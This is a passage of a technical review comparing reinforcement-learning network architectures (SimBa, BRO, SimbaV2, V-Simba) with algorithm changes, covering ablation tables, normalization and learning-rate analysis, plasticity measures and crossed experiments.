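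| Benchmark | SAC | SAC with SimBa | BRO (Fast) | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, easy and medium (20 tasks) | 679 | 823 | 834 | 836 |
| DMC-Hard (7 tasks) | 136 | 706 | 693 | 491 |
| MyoSuite (10 tasks, % success) | 61 | 74 | 71 | 65 |
| HumanoidBench (14 tasks) | 402 | 736 | 623 | 788 |

On DMC-Hard, replacing SAC's network with SimBa moves SAC from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The 570-point gain is larger than any other algorithm's lead over SAC. Only BRO's lead, at 557 points, comes close, and BRO is itself built on SAC with a large normalized network.

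The gains are more uneven on the 20 easier tasks, where more than half of the total comes from two tasks in which a four-legged robot walks or runs and plain SAC scores below 150. On the other 18, SimBa adds about 72 points on average. On five of the ten MyoSuite tasks, SAC has the same success rate with either network. In four of these it already succeeds at least 90% of the time, and in the fifth it never succeeds. Lee and colleagues also found that the advantage grows with the number of entries in the observation, so a benchmark made up of pendulums and cartpoles, which have few, would have given a much weaker result.

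### BRO, and the disagreement over plain SAC

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, had reached a less purely architectural conclusion earlier the same year. They trained more than 15,000 agents while developing BRO, which combines SAC with a large critic and several changes to the algorithm. The network, BroNet, applies layer normalization after every fully connected layer inside and before the residual blocks:

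$$x_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_0\,o)), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{LN}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_1 x_l))\big)$$

BRO makes several other changes to SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation, while BRO uses the average. BRO's critics also predict quantiles of the return, not only the mean. BRO adds a second actor that explores more optimistically, and it resets all networks to new random weights from time to time. Its replay ratio, the number of training updates per environment step, is ten, compared with two for SAC in the same study.

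BRO reached an IQM of 0.945 out of a possible 1 after a million steps on 40 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MyoSuite and Meta-World (a robot arm that manipulates objects). TD-MPC2 reached 0.842 and SAC 0.316. BRO still reached 0.878 with a replay ratio of 2, so most of its lead over SAC doesn't come from training more often on the same data.

Nauman and colleagues also tested every combination of five critic sizes, from 0.55 to 26 million parameters, and five replay ratios, from 1 to 15. Increasing either one improved performance, but increasing the critic's size helped more and added less training time, because a graphics processor can compute a wide layer in parallel while updates have to happen one after another. A critic with 5 million parameters and a replay ratio of 1 performed better than one with 1 million and a ratio of 15, and it trained five times as fast. The gains from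 size levelled off at around 5 million parameters. This is good evidence that network size mattered more than one other important setting in this system, but the replay ratio is a hyperparameter, so these results by themselves don't show whether architecture matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Nauman and colleagues tested BRO's parts at different critic sizes. Quantile critics, optimistic exploration and smaller batches all improved the scores when the critic had 1 or 5 million parameters, but not when it had 26 million. The researchers suggest that a large critic can mostly replace such additions.

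Another possible explanation is that BRO's scores left little room for an addition to improve them. On the ten tasks in these tests, BRO already scored above 90% of the maximum at 5 million parameters and about the same at 26 million. Telling the two explanations apart would require harder tasks or scores from earlier in training.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a better network is enough to make SAC perform well. Lee and colleagues report that SAC needs no change other than SimBa. But when Nauman and colleagues put BroNet into plain SAC, the best agent reached only about 25% of the maximum on their ten tasks, compared with over 90% for BRO. They concluded that a good network also needs the right algorithm.

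A difference between the two networks probably isn't the main reason. Lee and colleagues also tested BroNet inside SAC, and on DMC-Hard it improved as they made it larger, though less than SimBa did. But they gave all networks SimBa's input normalization, which BroNet originally lacks. And what they call SAC is not quite the SAC of the BRO study:

| Setting | SAC in the BRO study | BRO | SAC with SimBa |
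|---|---|---|---|
| Running input normalization | no | no | yes |
| Uses the lower of two critics | yes | no | only on HumanoidBench |
| Weight decay | no | yes | yes |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 | chosen by a heuristic from TD-MPC2 |
| Replay ratio | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Periodic resets | no | yes | no |
| Optimistic second actor | no | yes | no |

SAC with SimBa therefore shares two of BRO's changes, weight decay and the less pessimistic critic. Going back to the lower of two estimates was among the most damaging changes to BRO that Nauman and colleagues tried, along with shrinking the critic and cutting the replay ratio to 1. The less pessimistic critic is also part of the learning rule under the narrow definition, since it changes the critic's target.

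The two papers also use different tasks. Half of the ten tasks in the BRO test come from Meta-World, where plain SAC does poorly and BRO nearly always succeeds. The SimBa paper has no Meta-World tasks. If optimistic exploration matters more for manipulating objects than for walking, both results could be right.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "only the network". A decisive experiment would run both networks inside one fixed version of SAC on both sets of tasks, then switch the settings in the table one at a time. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Taking the two together, I think a well-normalized network accounts for a large part of the gain on the dog and humanoid tasks, but more has to change besides the network than the SimBa result suggests.

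Nauman and colleagues' own data support the first half of this. With the rest of BRO unchanged, its final return on the dog tasks was 764 with BroNet, 167 with a plain network and 74 with a spectrally normalized one. They also found that a plain five-layer network with layer normalization did about as well as BroNet over all ten tasks, and that the residual connections mattered mainly for the dog tasks.

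### SimbaV2

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revised SimBa so that neither features nor weights can grow during training. SimbaV2 replaces layer normalization by scaling every feature vector to length 1, and after each update it scales the weight vectors back to length 1 too. In place of the residual sum it uses a learned mixture,

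$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{norm}\big((1-\alpha)\odot h_l + \alpha\odot \tilde{h}_l\big)$$

where $h_l$ is the block's input, $\tilde{h}_l$ its transformed version, $\alpha$ a learned vector of mixing weights, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and norm the scaling to length 1. Scaling the observation itself to length 1 would make $[1, 0]$ and $[2, 0]$ identical, so SimbaV2 first appends a constant to it, which preserves the information about its size.

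SimbaV2 also makes two changes outside the layers. Its critic is categorical: it assigns probabilities to 101 possible returns between −5 and 5, and its loss compares the predicted probabilities with target probabilities. And it rescales the rewards,

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma_{G}^2 + \epsilon},\; G_{\text{highest}}/5\right)}$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the running variance of the discounted return and $G_{\text{highest}}$ the highest value so far. This keeps the returns in the range that the critic can represent.

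With SAC and a replay ratio of 2, SimbaV2 averaged 0.892 over 57 tasks. SimBa averaged 0.780, TD-MPC2 0.749 and the fast version of BRO 0.731. Lee and colleagues say that SimbaV2 achieves this without algorithmic modifications. Under the narrow definition that isn't right, because a new loss is a change to the algorithm. Their design study allows a rough check of how much it matters, as it removes one element at a time:

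| Benchmark | SimBa | SimbaV2 | SimbaV2, ordinary critic loss | SimbaV2, no reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5 tasks) | 1.147 | 1.617 | 1.343 | 1.395 |
| DMC, easier tasks (21) | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| DMC-Hard (7) | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| MyoSuite (10) | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.840 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | 0.606 | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.735 |
| All (57) | 0.780 | 0.892 | 0.846 | 0.852 |

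The source of the improvement over SimBa varies by benchmark. On the MuJoCo tasks, removing the categorical loss lowers the score by 0.274 and removing reward scaling lowers it by 0.222, so these two could account for the whole improvement of 0.470. On MyoSuite, the categorical loss alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On HumanoidBench, most of the improvement remains when either the loss or reward scaling is removed, which suggests that the network produced it. On the DeepMind Control tasks, there was little improvement.

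These estimates are loose because the removals used three seeds, with margins of around 0.1 on several benchmarks, and the effects of separate removals don't have to add up. The largest drop in the study came from an architectural change. When the observation was no longer scaled to length 1, the overall average fell to 0.809.

The MuJoCo tasks also have a disproportionate effect on the average score. Lee and colleagues divide MuJoCo returns by the score of an older algorithm, TD3, so a good agent can score well above 1, while scores on most of the other tasks stop near 1. The five MuJoCo tasks account for almost 40% of SimbaV2's average gain over SimBa across all 57 tasks.

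The evidence for the new normalization is stronger when the agent trains more often on its data. SimbaV2 kept improving at higher replay ratios, reaching an average of 0.911 at a ratio of 8, but a variant with the categorical critic and reward scaling and without the new normalization did not keep improving.

### V-Simba and its ablation table

*V-Simba* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) adapted the design for agents that learn from camera images. V-Simba shrinks the images early, so later layers have less to compute, and applies layer normalization throughout a small convolutional network with residual connections. It also uses weight decay, a categorical critic and reward scaling. With SAC and randomly shifted images, it matched or beat the best earlier methods on 29 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Meta-World and Adroit, a benchmark with a dexterous robot hand. The main runs used five seeds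 and the same hyperparameters for all tasks.

V-Simba performs much better than DrQ-v2, whose network most work in this area had adopted. The gains don't come from a bigger model, since V-Simba has 5.0 million parameters to DrQ-v2's 7.2 million. It also trains in 4.8 hours, compared with 5.4 for DrQ-v2. However, the algorithm changes along with the network. DrQ-v2 uses DDPG, while V-Simba uses SAC with a different critic loss and rescaled rewards, although Kim and colleagues describe the comparison as replacing DrQ-v2's network.

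A smaller test in their appendix better isolates the network's effect. They ran four networks, including those of DrQ-v2 and V-Simba, under both DDPG and SAC on a task where the dog has to stand up. V-Simba's network performed best under both algorithms. However, the test covered only one task, and a few settings specific to each network still differed.

The ablation table removes V-Simba's components one at a time and averages over all 29 tasks:

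| Variant | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete V-Simba | 0.549 ± 0.060 | |
| No normalization layers | 0.492 ± 0.081 | −0.057 |
| No weight decay | 0.492 ± 0.080 | −0.057 |
| No input normalization | 0.502 ± 0.083 | −0.047 |
| No categorical critic | 0.504 ± 0.079 | −0.045 |
| No reward scaling | 0.519 ± 0.080 | −0.030 |
| Layer normalization without its learned scale and offset | 0.522 ± 0.063 | −0.027 |
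| No residual connections | 0.526 ± 0.081 | −0.023 |

Each variant had only three seeds, and every average in the table lies within the complete version's margin of error. Judging by the averages alone, the categorical critic contributes about as much as input normalization and twice as much as the residual connections. Kim and colleagues colour-code any drop of more than 10% as "catastrophic", including two here that could be mostly noise.

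Every removal lowered the score on all three benchmarks, 21 comparisons out of 21. But all 21 use the same runs of the complete version, so if those three seeds were lucky, every variant would look worse even if some of the removed parts don't help. The DeepMind Control results also suggest that noise is playing a part, since removing only the input normalization gave 0.401, while removing all normalization, inputs included, gave 0.442. The table can't support a ranking of the components, or a division of V-Simba's gain between network and algorithm.

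### Rivals that keep their old networks

In all these comparisons, the new network goes into one algorithm, usually SAC, and the rival algorithms keep their own networks. Lee and colleagues (in both papers) and Kim and colleagues take rival scores from earlier publications where they can, and otherwise run the rivals with the original code or recommended settings. This is a fair way to show that the new agent is good, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SAC with a good network beats other algorithms that also have one.

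The SimBa paper includes a small experiment of this kind. With their usual networks, TD-MPC2 scores 355 points higher on DMC-Hard than SAC, a simpler algorithm. With SimBa, SAC leads the standard TD-MPC2 by 215 points. When Lee and colleagues also put SimBa into TD-MPC2's encoder, the part that processes observations, TD-MPC2 gained about 170 points, which cut SAC's lead to about 45. Which algorithm scores higher therefore depends on the architecture. The comparison is imperfect because TD-MPC2 was run with three seeds and its encoder stayed the same size, while SAC's networks grew.

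Published settings can also perform poorly on new tasks. CrossQ, a variant of SAC that uses batch normalization and a wide critic, scored 1.475 on the MuJoCo tasks in the SimbaV2 comparison, better than SimBa. In the BRO study, it reached an IQM of only 0.042 on 40 other tasks. Nauman and colleagues note that its developers had tried it on only a fraction of those tasks. The low score probably reflects the settings carried over to new tasks more than CrossQ's network or learning rule.

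The bias can also work against the new method. Several of the methods compared with V-Simba had settings tuned for individual tasks, and one of them, DrM, received the robot's sensor readings as well as the images on Adroit. V-Simba had no task-specific tuning and didn't receive the sensor readings.

### Null and mixed results

Enlarging the actor is the clearest example of a network change that doesn't help. Both Nauman and colleagues and the SimBa study found that it brought no benefit and sometimes lowered scores, even in agents that gained a great deal from a larger critic. The benefit of a larger network therefore depends on which network is enlarged. Better architectures also don't always help at small sizes. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, SimBa and SimbaV2 performed about equally with 0.3 million critic parameters, and their scores diverged only as the critic grew.

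There is less evidence outside continuous control. Nauman and colleagues replaced the Q-network of SR-SPR, an agent for Atari 100k, with BroNet on three games, using five seeds. At the original settings, the score rose from −10.5 to 4.8 in Pong but fell from 715 to 399 in Seaquest and from 24.5 to 13.5 in Breakout. Resetting the network four times as often reversed all three comparisons with the original agent. BroNet then scored higher in Seaquest (782) and Breakout (33.3) but lower in Pong (−12.0).

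BroNet did better with recorded data, where it improved three methods on 15 maze and robot-hand tasks. One method is purely offline, and the other two combine recorded data with online training.

Results can also differ between papers by largely the same team. In 2024, Lee and colleagues reported that SAC with SimBa kept improving on DMC-Hard as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, without resets. In the SimbaV2 paper, SAC with SimBa levels off at a ratio of 2 on the same seven tasks. The first paper used its result to show SimBa's advantage over BRO, and the second used its result to show SimbaV2's advantage over SimBa.

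## Why a change of network moves the score

A new network changes several aspects of training at once, including how far the critic's errors spread, how quickly the weights can change and how many units still respond to their inputs, so the score alone can't show which of these mattered. A few of the proposed explanations follow from algebra or are supported by experiments that changed the suspected cause directly. The others rely on internal measurements that look worse in agents that score worse, and these may be symptoms of bad learning rather than its cause.

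### Errors that come back through the critic's targets

A critic computes its own targets, so an update that raises its estimate for one state usually raises the target too. Whether the estimate can catch up depends on the network. Suppose the critic's last layer is linear, so $Q = w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features from the earlier layers. On a single transition, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $w$ multiplies the gap between target and estimate by

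$$1 + \eta\,(\gamma\,\phi'\cdot\phi - \phi\cdot\phi)$$

where $\phi'$ is the feature vector of the next state. If there is only one feature, with value 1 now and 2 in the next state, and all rewards are zero, then a critic with $w = 1$ has an estimate of 1 and a target of 1.98. Both true values are 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step moves $w$ to 1.098 and widens the gap from 0.98 to about 1.08, and every further step widens it by another 10%.

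If all feature vectors have the same length, $\phi'\cdot\phi$ can't exceed $\phi\cdot\phi$, and small steps always shrink the gap. SimBa comes close to meeting this condition because it normalizes its features just before the last layer. Equal lengths rule out only one kind of runaway error, since updates on other transitions and changes in the earlier layers can still push the estimate the wrong way.

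Nauman and colleagues recorded internal training metrics for BRO on the dog tasks with three different networks. All figures except the return are averages over training. The TD error measures the mismatch between the critic's estimate and its target.

| | BroNet | Spectral normalization | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Gradient norm | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
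| Mean Q-value | 58.06 | 153.85 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

Rewards on these tasks are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so discounted rewards can't add up to more than about 100. SAC's exploration bonus changes that limit somewhat, but not enough to explain the 120,000 estimated by the plain network's critic. That estimate was therefore wrong by a factor of about a thousand, while BroNet's average estimate of 58 is believable for an agent that ends up earning about 0.76 per step.

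Still, these measurements don't predict the ranking. The plain network looks worst on all three, yet its return is more than twice that of the spectrally normalized network, whose gradients and Q-values stay moderate. Nauman and colleagues conclude that a single cause is difficult to identify.

Changing the learning rule gives better evidence. BRO does much better without SAC's rule of using the lower of two critics' estimates, and it still doesn't overestimate. Its regularized network probably already prevents overestimation, so the rule only adds a downward bias. This would explain why the same rule can help with one network and hurt with another.

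### Normalization and the size of a learning step

Normalization also affects how fast a network learns, as Kim and colleagues explain in motivating V-Simba's design. Let a layer compute $f(W) = \mathrm{Norm}(Wx)$, and multiply all its weights by a positive number $c$. Every entry of $Wx$ becomes $c$ times as large, and so does the standard deviation by which the normalization divides, so $c$ cancels:

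$$f(cW) = f(W)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $W$ brings out a factor of $c$ on the left, $c\,\nabla f(cW) = \nabla f(W)$, and therefore

$$\nabla f(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(W).$$

Only the direction of the weights affects the output, so a step changes the output only by turning them. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, and weights that are twice as long must move twice as far to turn by the same angle. With plain gradient descent, each step therefore turns them only a quarter as far. Most agents here use the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) notes that an Adam step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. With Adam, doubling the weights makes each step turn them about half as far.

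The weights also tend to grow without any outside push. Stretching $W$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient $g$ has no component along $W$, and each plain gradient step is at a right angle to it:

$$\|W - \eta g\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Every such step makes the weights longer and the next step less effective. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how this can eventually stall learning. A gradual slowdown often helps in supervised learning, where the labels stay fixed, but a reinforcement-learning agent keeps meeting new data and new targets. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues warn that the agent's effective learning rate may fall to nearly zero too soon.

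Two common remedies are weight decay and fixing the length of the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, so their length settles where the shrinking balances the growth. SimbaV2 fixes the length, so the weights can't grow. Lyle and colleagues combine normalization layers with a similar constraint on the weights, which keeps the effective learning rate constant unless the experimenter changes it. This made agents more robust to changing data, both in artificial tests and on Atari games played singly or in sequence. This result is better evidence that weight growth lowers scores than a correlation between the two, because the method acts directly on the suspected cause.

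Fixing the weights' length also removes the automatic slowdown in learning, so the experimenter has to lower the learning rate directly. SimbaV2 lowers it from 0.0001 to 0.00003 over training. When Lee and colleagues kept it constant, the average score over 57 tasks fell from 0.892 to 0.863, although with three seeds that drop is within the margin of error.

The derivation is exact only where normalization directly follows the weights, as it does after every hidden layer in BroNet. In SimBa's blocks, normalization comes before the weights, and the measured behaviour is more complicated. Lee and colleagues tracked the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in SimBa's critic and found that it rose in the earlier layers and fell in the output layers over training, so a single learning rate had increasingly different effects on different parts of the network. The ratio stayed steady in SimbaV2,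 which fits the explanation. But SimbaV2 differs from SimBa in several other ways, so the steadier ratio may not be the reason for its higher scores.

Nauman and colleagues also replaced spectral normalization with layer normalization in the residual blocks from Bjorck and colleagues' study. Performance improved but remained below BroNet's. This shows that the kind of normalization matters, but not whether normalization works by controlling step size, the critic's estimates, or both.

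### Losing the ability to learn

A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning from new data. Researchers can't measure it directly and use several stand-ins.

The most common is the share of dormant units. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) credits Sokar and colleagues, in 2023, with first identifying the build-up of such units in deep reinforcement learning. Unit $i$ of a layer with $H$ units gets the score

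$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is its activation on input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a batch. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so it can't recover through further training on those inputs. If enough units go silent, the network effectively becomes smaller.

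This measure works less well on newer networks. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* reports that the measure fails to identify units that have stopped learning in BroNet, which uses residual paths and layer normalization. Resetting the units it does flag doesn't restore the agent's ability to learn. A low dormant count in a normalized network may therefore be weak evidence of plasticity.

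In their dog-standing test, Kim and colleagues tracked several stand-ins for the networks of DrQ-v2, IMPALA, MR.Q and V-Simba under both DDPG and SAC, measuring every 10,000 updates:

- **Sharpness** is the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights.
- **Dormant ratio** is the share of dormant units, with $\tau = 0.1$.
- **Feature diversity** is how much the feature vectors for different inputs differ in direction. A value near zero means that the features have collapsed, and the network represents all inputs almost identically.
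- **Norms** are the sizes of the features, weights and gradients.

With both algorithms, the DrQ-v2 and IMPALA networks had sharp losses, many dormant units, low feature diversity and growing norms. V-Simba's network did well on all of these and had the highest return. But MR.Q's network had fewer dormant units and more diverse features than V-Simba's, and still scored lower. Kim and colleagues call the measurements "diagnostic rather than predictive" for this reason.

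They add that sharpness matched the order of the returns most consistently. This is weak support, because there were only four networks and six measurements. If the measurements were independent and unrelated to return, there would still be a little more than a one-in-five chance that at least one of them put the four networks in exactly the right order.

*PRIME* (2026) gives a similar example in which several agents control drones for emergency communication. PRIME periodically resets parts of its networks, and about 10–18% of its units were dormant, compared with 40–45% for the standard method. But a variant with nearly the same share of dormant units had an abrupt drop in return partway through training.

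#### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a network's features use. It is calculated from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix whose rows are the feature vectors for a batch of observations:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Three equal singular values give a rank of 3. If one value makes up 90% of the total and the other two make up 5% each, the rank is about 1.5. A falling rank suggests that the network is losing the ability to distinguish between situations.

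In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train simulated legged robots with plain networks and with a version of SimBa. On flat terrain, SimBa's feature rank was about 17 to 24 higher on each of three robots. They then doubled the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of data, which is known to damage training. The table shows the Spot robot's feature rank and gait reward, one component of the total reward, after about 1,000 iterations with five seeds.

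| Network | Rank, 5 passes | Rank, 10 passes | Gait reward, 5 passes | Gait reward, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, smallest | 76.1 | 83.9 | 6.35 | 5.92 |
| Plain, largest | 68.2 | 92.4 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| SimBa, 1 block | 94.7 | 112.6 | 7.16 | 7.22 |
| SimBa, 2 blocks | 97.3 | 123.6 | 8.12 | 8.05 |
| SimBa, 4 blocks | 92.3 | 121.2 | 8.34 | 8.20 |

The rank rose for all five networks, while the gait reward fell for four of them and barely changed for the fifth. So raising the rank doesn't by itself improve the policy.

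SimBa's higher rank is also less consistent than the main comparison suggests. In the environment that Tommaselli and colleagues used to prepare policies for the physical robot, SimBa's feature rank was lower than the plain networks' (about 11 to 13, compared with about 19 to 23), with similar rewards and one run each. On flat terrain, two sets of runs of the same length gave ranks of 35 and 89 for the smallest plain network, and 61 and 94 for the smallest SimBa network. Differences this large make it hard to compare ranks between studies.

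A severe collapse in rank seems to be a warning sign. When Tommaselli and colleagues removed the residual connections from the four-block SimBa network, the rank fell from 79 to 6 and the total reward from 361 to 256. Removing them from the one-block network left the reward about the same. These are single-seed results, and they don't show whether the collapse lowered the reward or both had the same cause.

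#### Resets as a test

Resetting the network gives more direct evidence. A reset erases the weights but keeps the stored experience, so if an agent improves afterwards, something about its old weights was probably holding it back. Lee and colleagues found that resets helped SimBa at high replay ratios but slightly hurt SimbaV2. Nauman and colleagues found that BRO benefits from resets, but that BRO with its largest critic and no resets nearly matches standard BRO with resets. These results suggest that the state of the weights limits some agents, and that a different network can remove much of the need for resets. They don't show what is wrong with the old weights, which might have lost plasticity or fitted the early data too closely.

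A larger network can make the problem worse. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large SimBa networks develop more dormant units in the critic and shrinking gradients late in training. Large networks with many of their connections removed mostly avoid this.

### The layer between the encoder and the dense layers

Agents that learn from images usually have a convolutional encoder followed by fully connected, or dense, layers. The encoder outputs $C$ feature maps, each a grid of $H \times W$ numbers, and the network flattens them into one vector. The first dense layer, with $D$ units, needs $H \times W \times C \times D$ weights. With 32 maps of 11 by 11 and 512 units, that is about 2 million weights.

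Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this connection is the main reason larger networks do worse on such tasks. They trained Rainbow on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps with five seeds. Making every layer four times as wide lowered the score. Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one, lowered it by nearly as much. Dormant units were also concentrated in the dense layer, though the percentages aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' because the threshold for dormancy was 0.001, a hundred times stricter than theirs.

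Their remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with a single number, the average of its entries. If $F_c(i,j)$ is the entry of map $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the dense layer receives

$$g_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} F_c(i,j)$$

In the example above, pooling reduces the number of inputs from 3,872 to 32, which leaves about 16,000 weights. With pooling, widening the network improved performance. On the 20 games, pooling did better than pruning, layer normalization, weight decay and a mixture-of-experts layer. It also improved results on the full set of 60 games, Atari 100k and Procgen, a benchmark of randomly generated game levels.

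These experiments show fairly convincingly where the problem is, but less clearly why it arises. Having fewer weights seems to help, because removing 90% of the connections in the dense layer alone also raised the score. But the features matter too, since performance improved greatly when Sokar and Castro made the encoder deeper and kept the widened dense layer. Average pooling also beat max pooling, even though both pass on the same number of inputs. Sokar and Castro note that their findings may not apply to agents that don't use images, whose networks aren't divided into an encoder and dense layers in this way.

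### The same settings, a different network

Sokar and Castro kept the default settings at every width, including a learning rate of 0.0000625. That may account for part of the drop. With Adam, one step can change a unit's total input by up to about

$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $x_i$ their values. If all the inputs are around 1, a unit with 3,872 of them can move by about 0.24 in one step, while a unit with 32 can move by only 0.002. So the same learning rate has a very different effect with and without pooling. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* cites evidence that a high learning rate can make units die, so a step that is too large could also produce the dormant units. Testing this would require tuning the learning rate separately at each width.

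Henderson and colleagues measured a related effect in PPO using KL divergence, a measure of how much an update changes the policy's action probabilities. The divergence per update was on average 33.52 times as large with the (400, 300) policy network as with the (64, 64) network. For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the policy moved about six times as far per update, and PPO's clipping can't reverse a step that has already gone too far.

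This makes PPO's collapse on Hopper with the larger network look more like a tuning problem than a limit on what that network can do. The larger updates were measured, but whether they caused the collapse remains untested.

Theory supports tuning the learning rate to the network. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* (2025) shows that in multi-layer networks without nonlinear activations, set up in the usual way, the best learning rate moves towards zero as the layers get wider. With μP, a scheme that adjusts the initial weights and learning rate to the width, it approaches a fixed nonzero value. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training targets also change, but the same concern applies to any comparison that widens a network and keeps its old learning rate. The wider network is then under-tuned and scores lower than it could.

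The legged-robot study avoids much of this problem. Tommaselli and colleagues searched for a good starting learning rate for each type of network, and chose 0.0015 for SimBa, 0.001 for most of the plain networks and 0.0006 for the largest. Their version of PPO also adjusts the learning rate during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Averaged over five sizes of each type, SimBa's reward on flat terrain was higher than the plain networks' by about 25% on Spot, 7% on the H1 humanoid and 5% on ANYmal-D. On rough terrain, it was about equal on H1 and slightly lower on ANYmal-D. These differences are much smaller than SimBa's gains with SAC on the dog and humanoid tasks. Better tuning is only one possible reason, because the algorithm and tasks differ too. SimBa also normalized its observations and the plain networks didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers.

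The dog-task measurements from BRO raise the same issue. All three networks ran inside BRO, whose settings Nauman and colleagues had developed together with BroNet. Some of the plain network's enormous gradients and value estimates may therefore come from a learning rate that was too high for it. A lower learning rate might narrow the gap in returns, and testing one would help separate the effect of the network from that of its settings.

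## Experiments that cross several algorithms with several networks

When two agents differ in both learning rule and network, their scores can't show which difference mattered. *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* (Nasir, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of DQN. Each agent first learned to balance a pole, then reused part of its network to learn to land a spacecraft. Double DQN, as usually defined, keeps DQN's network but changes the learning target, using one copy of the network to pick the next action and another to estimate its value. Dueling DQN changes the network. Reusing the old layers didn't hurt Double DQN, but Dueling DQN did worse with them than when it started from scratch.

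Nasir and colleagues link the result to architecture, but they tested only two of the four combinations of target and network. They left out plain DQN and an agent with both changes, so Double DQN's protection could just as well come from its new target.

A crossed experiment trains every algorithm with every network. The same runs then show the main effects, which are the average effects of changing the algorithm and of changing the network, in the same units and on the same tasks. They also show the interaction, which is how much the network's effect depends on the algorithm. If a new network adds 30 points to one algorithm's score and 10 to another's, the interaction is 20 points. Testing only the first algorithm would suggest that the network adds 30 points in general.

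### Larger networks for three offline algorithms

The largest crossed study is about offline learning. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 50,000 experiments with three algorithms that all build on TD3, a refinement of DDPG:

- **TD3+BC** follows the critic's slope like DDPG, with an extra term that pulls the actor towards the actions in the dataset.
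- **AWAC** trains the actor to imitate the dataset's actions, each with a weight proportional to $\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$. The advantage $A$ is how much better the critic rates an action than the policy's average action, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one.
- **IQL** updates its actor in the same way as AWAC, but its critic never has to rate actions that aren't in the dataset.

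Their new benchmark, MOOD, tests what happens when the data come from agents with different goals. It has 15 tasks for four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. The mixed dataset for the humanoid, for example, combines the experience of agents that learned to stand, walk and run, with all rewards recalculated for the task being learned. Scores are percentages of the best return in the data.

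Adding data made the agents worse when they used the standard network of two layers of 256 units. With that network, AWAC scored 62 on the humanoid's standing task when it learned from the standing data alone, but only 2 when it learned from all three datasets. With a larger network, it scored 80 after learning from the same three datasets. Cetin and colleagues suggest that a small network wastes capacity on things that don't matter for the task, such as learning how to value different ways of running when the goal is to stand.

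The larger network has an actor with five layers of 1,024 units and critics with three layers of 256. On the humanoid, this gives the actor about 50 times as many weights and each critic less than twice as many. Cetin and colleagues enlarged the actor more because they found its depth more important. The opposite was true in the online experiments with BRO and SimBa. This may be because imitating a mixture of behaviours takes a larger actor than following a critic does, but neither set of experiments tests that explanation.

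They also tried a network of similar size built from the residual blocks of Bjorck and colleagues, with spectral normalization. For each design choice and task, they searched over the algorithm's settings and reported the best configuration's results, averaged over five seeds. They describe a search over learning rates for the larger networks, but it is unclear whether they did the same for the standard one, so better tuning might account for part of the gain.

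The table shows their results averaged over tasks or environments. AntMaze is the D4RL benchmark in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, and ExoRL consists of data from agents that explored without a task.

| Test | Network | Critics | IQL | AWAC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOD, mixed data | Standard | 2 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| | Large, plain | 2 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 92.6 |
| | Large, residual | 2 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
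| | Large, plain | 5 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| D4RL locomotion | Standard | 2 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| | Large, plain | 5 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
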